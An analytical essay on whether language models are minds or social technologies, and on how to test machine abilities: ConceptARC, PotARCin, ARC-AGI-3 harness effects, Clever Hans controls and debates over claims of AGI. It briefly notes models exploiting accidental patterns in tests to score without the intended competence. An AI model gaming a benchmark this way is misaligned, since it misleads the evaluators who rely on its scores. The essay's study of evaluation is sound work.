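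Suppose that 99 out of 100 written solutions to a problem use a method that fails, and one uses a method that works. A model trained to match the text would ideally use the working method 1% of the time. If the model is instead trained to maximize its score from a checker that gives 1 point for a valid solution and 0 for anything else, its average score equals the probability that it uses the working method, so it would ideally use that method every time. The aim is now to find what is correct rather than to reproduce what people wrote. But the model still has to produce the working method before the checker can reward it, and learning from the text makes that likely.

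Shalizi wrote in a 2025 footnote that developers could deliberately train a model away from the patterns of its text, and that "the possibilities here are huge".

### Two results from autumn 2026

In October 2026 an AI system found a much faster way to solve 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value. Checking all the assignments of $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed by any method had to grow at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed positive number $c$.

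Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than $n$, the number of variables. If the exponent were $\sqrt{n}$, for example, it would be only 100 for a problem with 10,000 variables.

A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Cutts reports in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026) that Alpöge published a four-page brief and held back a 250,000-page draft by the AI that he regarded as "slop". The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge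 guided the work, but Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

These results refute the claim that language models only transmit what people already know. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to pass on, and most specialists believed that the 3-SAT algorithm could not exist. Yiu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that models "are not innovators themselves", which was a reasonable reading of the evidence then but is no longer true. Shalizi's statement that models "aren't reasoning systems" is also hard to maintain, unless reasoning requires more than getting from known facts to a new and correct conclusion. The 3-SAT result is harder to dismiss, because no mathematician was guiding the model when it found the main idea.

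A defender could reply that mathematics is a special case. Yiu and colleagues define innovation by contact with the outside world, and finding a proof doesn't require any, because a proof follows from axioms that people have already written down. But by that standard a mathematician who proves a theorem by thought alone isn't innovating either. The reply does support the narrower claim that success in mathematics doesn't show that models can discover things by experiment. Models do run experiments on software, with mixed results. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed runs for a finding.

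In July, Mitchell had discussed a smaller discovery in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried. She was willing to call this creative, but it also reminded her of EURISKO, an early discovery program that produced hundreds of combinations of ideas, from which a human had to pick the few good ones. She doubted that success in mathematics would carry over to other fields, since Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 had not led to much elsewhere.

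The comparison with EURISKO is weaker now that a proof checker can do much of the sorting. Deep Blue is not a close parallel either, since it could only play chess, while people use Claude models for many kinds of work. Her doubt about other fields is still reasonable, because few of them have anything like a proof checker. Even mathematics involves more than proving things. After an earlier round of results, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

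### Libraries, bureaucracies and agents

The comparison with a library is now the weakest part of the framing, because a library can't prove a theorem, whereas an organisation can. Shalizi retells how Herbert Simon and Allen Newell first ran their theorem-proving program in 1956, before their computer arrived. They gave index cards with instructions to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each person carried out one part of the program. The group proved the theorems, although the children, aged nine to thirteen, presumably did not follow the logic. So a system can produce a proof even if no single mind in it understands that proof.

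This makes the comparison with social institutions defensible, but it also means that calling a model a social technology doesn't rule out comparing it with people at particular tasks. It makes sense to ask whether a research team is better at a problem than a lone researcher, and so to ask the same about a model and a mathematician. Gopnik needs her separate argument, that different kinds of intelligence trade off against one another, to object to adding up the results.

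The models depend on human records as much as ever. People posed both problems and wrote the mathematics from which the models learned. But human mathematicians depend on their predecessors too, so this doesn't settle whether a model is a mind. Today's systems also don't fit neatly into either of the categories that Farrell and colleagues distinguished. A coding agent acts on its surroundings when it runs a program and revises its plan when the program fails, which meets part of their description of an agent, but a person has usually set its overall goal.

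Farrell and Shalizi have kept the framing but changed how they describe it. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they still called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They described language models as "no more than coarse-grainings" (simplified summaries) of their training text, with some further processing for more complex tasks. But they added that the models were also no less than that, and that it was astonishing to have summaries of whole bodies of culture that people could put to work. That further processing may explain much of what made the autumn's results possible.

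By late October the two were describing AI as more active. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, compares it to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great's conquests, as if those songs had grown to include huge amounts of practical knowledge and been "animated" so that they could act out their own story on the world. He denies both that AI is becoming an individual intelligence and that it merely parrots what people have said. This describes current systems better than the card catalogue does, and it concedes a good deal, because if a summary of human culture can act on the world by itself, people may have reason to fear what it does whether or not it has a mind.

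Gopnik also uses stories to explain the limits of AI. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, July 2026) uses a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. A golem is a clay figure that someone brings to life and then often can't control, and she told the Templeton Foundation that this is not the right story about current systems. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers offer to make soup from a stone and get the villagers to supply all the real ingredients. That is a fair picture of where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't explain how a model could produce something no person had supplied, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

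The prediction that AI will have social effects like those of earlier information technologies has held up better. Farrell and colleagues expected conflict between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) described a dispute over credit between OpenAI and an outside mathematician. By his account, the company had used millions of dollars' worth of computing to overtake the mathematician on a major problem. Farrell called the relationship predatory, a description OpenAI does not share. It is also unclear who can use what AI discovers, since reading Alpöge's unpublished draft at 100 pages a day would take nearly seven years.

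### What the metaphors do

Mitchell cares more about what each metaphor leads people to do than about which one is true. She wrote about AI metaphors in *Science* in November 2024 and again in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She thinks the trouble began in the 1950s, when John McCarthy got the new field named "artificial intelligence". Simon and Newell had preferred "complex information processing", which doesn't suggest a person.

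Researchers who picture a model as a mind find it natural to give it IQ and personality tests, or to use it in place of human subjects in psychological experiments. Someone studying a library would not think to do any of this. Mitchell herself doesn't keep strictly to the library picture. In the July interview with Quanta Magazine, she recommended testing AI with methods that psychologists developed to study the minds of babies and animals, which she called other kinds of "alien intelligence". Those methods may well be useful for AI too.

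Her example from copyright law is an argument by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to his own reading. If he may read textbooks and create new knowledge from them, he argued, a machine may too. The Yale Review essay points out that nobody could make this argument about a library. This is a good objection to his analogy, but it doesn't show that the training is unlawful. Libraries lend copyrighted books legally, and a court would still have to look at what the company copied and how the copying affected the authors.

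Mitchell expects people who see AI as a tool to want it regulated like a new medical device or car design. She expects people who see it as an agent that might "go rogue" to want stricter measures, such as limits on the computing power used for training, or strong evidence that a system won't deceive anyone. She is probably right about how people react, but the strictness of a rule doesn't have to depend on whether they see AI as a tool or an agent. Nobody thinks a nuclear reactor has a mind, but governments still require its operator to show that it is safe before switching it on.

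## How should machine abilities be tested if human tests mislead?

A medical licensing exam covers only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but examiners can assume that a student who does well also knows much of the rest. The assumption is reasonable because no student can memorise everything ever written about medicine. A language model comes much closer to doing so, and its training data may even include the exam. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability its designers had in mind, and a test can have this validity for people but not for machines.

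Mitchell made this argument in a December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and wrote it up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A model that has never seen a question may still piece the answer together from similar ones, or exploit an accidental pattern in the test. She warned, in a remark quoted in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability isn't the same as beating them at the ability. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) want researchers to replace human tests altogether, while Mitchell mainly asks for better experiments.

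### Clever Hans and the six principles

Psychologists who study babies and animals can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, and they have learned to be wary of reading adult human thoughts into them. Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow their methods. She proposes six principles, which Mitchell also published in *AI Magazine* in 2026. In brief:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things.
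2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Be curious about how the system produces its answers.
5. Distinguish performance (what a system does on a given test) from competence (the ability it has).
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Her main example of a control experiment is the case of Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and recognise composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Observers suspected that his trainer was signalling, but Hans could perform without the trainer, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if he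 couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for a slight change of expression that told him when to stop tapping, which Pfungst couldn't suppress in his own face.

Sending the trainer away was also a control experiment, but it ruled out only signals from the trainer. Each alternative explanation needs its own control, so researchers have to think of an explanation before they can test it.

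Ruling out other explanations for a test result can take a long time. A 2007 study reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top in the helping scene, and found that infants preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. A 2015 paper by the original study's first author disputed this, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell admires this kind of exchange and thinks AI research has too little of it. But this one took seventeen years, and an AI model is usually obsolete within one or two. Researchers who want to follow her advice need experiments they can quickly repeat on the next model.

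### Altered alphabets and coloured grids

Mitchell's work with Martha Lewis on letter puzzles is easy to repeat in this way. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? The usual answer is *pqrt*. A 2023 paper had reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models the same sort of puzzle with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. If *e* and *m* trade places, for example, the letter after *l* is *e*, so *jkl* should change to *jke*. A solver who relies on the familiar alphabet will wrongly answer *jkm*. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

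Her group's next study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, since accepted for NeurIPS 2026), used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The study used 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked three models to give the rule in words as well as the finished grid, then judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

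The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the grids right, against 73% for people, who saw pictures. But Mitchell reports that when a model's grid was right, its rule was the intended one only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

The 90% figure for people leaves out correct grids whose rule the researchers couldn't classify, often because it was unclear or missing. These made up 19% of people's correct grids. About 7% came with an unintended or wrong rule, so people gave a recognisably intended rule for about 74% of all their correct grids. Many of the unclassified answers may just reflect haste, so there is probably a real difference between people and models, but its size is uncertain.

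When the tasks were presented as images, o3 with access to programming tools stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could grasp the rule and still fail to apply it. Accuracy alone overstated the models' capacity for abstraction when they worked from text and understated it when they worked from images.

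### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than solve one puzzle. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, therefore tested five uses of each rule. A model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new examples follow it
- invent an example of its own
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

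The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term for success on a test that hides a failure to grasp the concept.

Five models from before GPT-6 Astra solved 63–89% of 400 public ARC puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21–58% of them. On 50 new puzzles handmade by the team, the models passed all five on 1–8%.

Much of this drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each test 85% of the time, with failures falling at random, passes all five on only

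$$0.85^5 \approx 44\%$$

of the puzzles. The models in fact did better than such a calculation from their own scores would predict, since easy puzzles tend to be easy in every form. The tests were also unequal. The program had to work on hundreds of examples, and on the new puzzles no model wrote a correct one more than 25% of the time, which put a ceiling on the combined score.

Beger and colleagues tried to distinguish failures of understanding from ordinary unreliability. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. Without the task of inventing an example, the rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like ones that repeating the same question would also have found.

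They also report that models often contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed about 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Low agreement is expected in these cases, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. Each test also took place in a fresh session, so the model couldn't consult the program it had written.

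The study shows that a single correct grid is weak evidence of a dependable skill, but it can't show that people are more dependable, because nobody gave people the five tests. Two or three team members tried the ordinary version of each new puzzle, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one of them succeeded. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning settings, which probably lowered their performance.

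### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

In one ConceptARC task, a person wrote that the answer was the colour in the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the values that occurred least often, sorted them and picked the second smallest. Its rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer. Beger and colleagues count such rules as different from the intended ones, but not as incorrect.

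More than one rule usually fits an ARC puzzle, and the designers' rule is the one people tend to find natural. A model that receives colours as numbers has no obvious reason to ignore the order of the numbers. The researchers acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as text. They also accept that non-human patterns can be valuable in science, such as in the study of proteins.

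In practice, a rule should be judged by whether it keeps working. Claude's rule would fail on a row where the middle colour wasn't the second smallest of the rarest values, so it is mistaken as an account of "the middle". Another strange rule might work on every grid that anyone could reasonably set, and calling that one a defect would be prejudice. Clever Hans had a real talent for reading faces, but it didn't help him when nobody present knew the answer. Testers can tell rules that fail from rules that keep working by changing the circumstances, as Pfungst did with Hans, but ConceptARC's single test grid per task doesn't allow this.

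In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues tested models on 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids. Their best model, the openly available Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%. That suggests many of its rules were fragile, or that it applied good rules inconsistently. They didn't test the leading commercial models.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal states. These tended to be similar for two tasks that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the grids looked quite different. Internal states were closer for tasks with the same operation than for tasks with different operations in 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The designers' own concepts, such as "inside and outside", predicted these similarities less well. So the model seems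 to form abstractions, though not quite the ones its testers had in mind. The researchers haven't yet shown that it uses these abstractions to solve the tasks.

Another approach is to judge a test by how well it predicts what a system will do next. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes research in *Nature* that gives each model a profile of abilities and uses it to predict success on unfamiliar tasks. This checks construct validity directly and doesn't require the model to reach its answers as a person would.

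### When human standards hide an ability

In her examples, Mitchell mostly warns against giving machines too much credit, but Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf worry as much about giving them too little. Their paper *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) distinguishes two errors. One is to overlook a side condition that stops a model from showing what it can do. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's method as not real competence because people don't work that way. They grant that models can also get answers right for the wrong reasons.

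Some small language models, for example, do badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, but assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. They have the knowledge but can't express it in the form the test requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, adds that people often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. Mitchell also uses the grammar example, so she and the two philosophers agree on this point.

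In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* commentary, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) draw a much bolder conclusion from the demand for fairness. They hold that AGI has arrived. They start from the common idea of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, they set out three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert work such as olympiad mathematics, and revolutionary discovery. They thought models had already met the first two, and that few humans meet the third.

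Their replies to objections follow the same pattern. They answer the complaint that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. When critics object that models need far more examples than a child does, they reply that a chess master who plays as well as another is no less skilled for having taken ten years to learn instead of one. They answer the objection that models lack bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whom nobody thought less intelligent for it. These replies work well against anyone who demands perfection from a machine and not from a person, but they do less to show that models can do almost everything people can.

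Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human abilities but call it anthropocentric to require the human abilities that involve a body. They could answer that moving about isn't a cognitive task, but then they would be choosing which human abilities count, as the companies did. They also mention the view that even humans don't have general intelligence, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Gopnik holds that view, so they leave her objection unanswered.

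Tim Maudlin objected in the same discussion that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because a vast look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without any intelligence. Where an answer came from is therefore relevant evidence, and asking about it isn't bias. A letter to *Nature*, discussed in Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, likewise denies that minds and language models are directly comparable, because we get our concept of intelligence from humans, a natural phenomenon we don't fully understand, whereas engineers built the models and know the principles on which they work. But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it solves a problem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says we don't understand why the method succeeded.

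Maudlin's point explains why an exam result means less for a machine than for a person. The point is weaker when a model solves an open problem, because nobody could have put the solution in a table before anyone had found it.

The longest reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with flexibility in the world, and that similar answers can come from very different processes. In one comparison, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating, but people held back when the evidence was thin while the models stayed confident. Writing in February 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of known techniques, a view that would be hard to defend after the autumn. Their complaint that models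 rely on people to set and check their work is easier to defend, although computers now do much of the checking in mathematics.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the claims of September 2026

Chollet's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial and error how each game works and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error gets a low score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

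In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model selects. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

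OpenAI had complained about the standard setup two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

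With the second harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, far above its best result with the standard one. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the result to the harness, but the second harness gave Astra no information about the games. Astra already had the competence, and the standard harness kept much of it from showing. The higher score is also the fairer comparison with people, because ARC Prize's human players kept their memories from move to move. The lower score is still useful because it measures how well a model copes when it can rely only on its own notes, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also manage.

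ARC Prize set its human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level, which leaves out everyone who gave up or failed. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels when it used the second harness and its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. By November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

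Success at these games is good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came out within days of the two statements, but a more capable internal model had produced it.

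Gary Marcus, one of Chen's critics, had earlier worked with Miles Brundage on a list of ten very different tasks. They said in advance that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.
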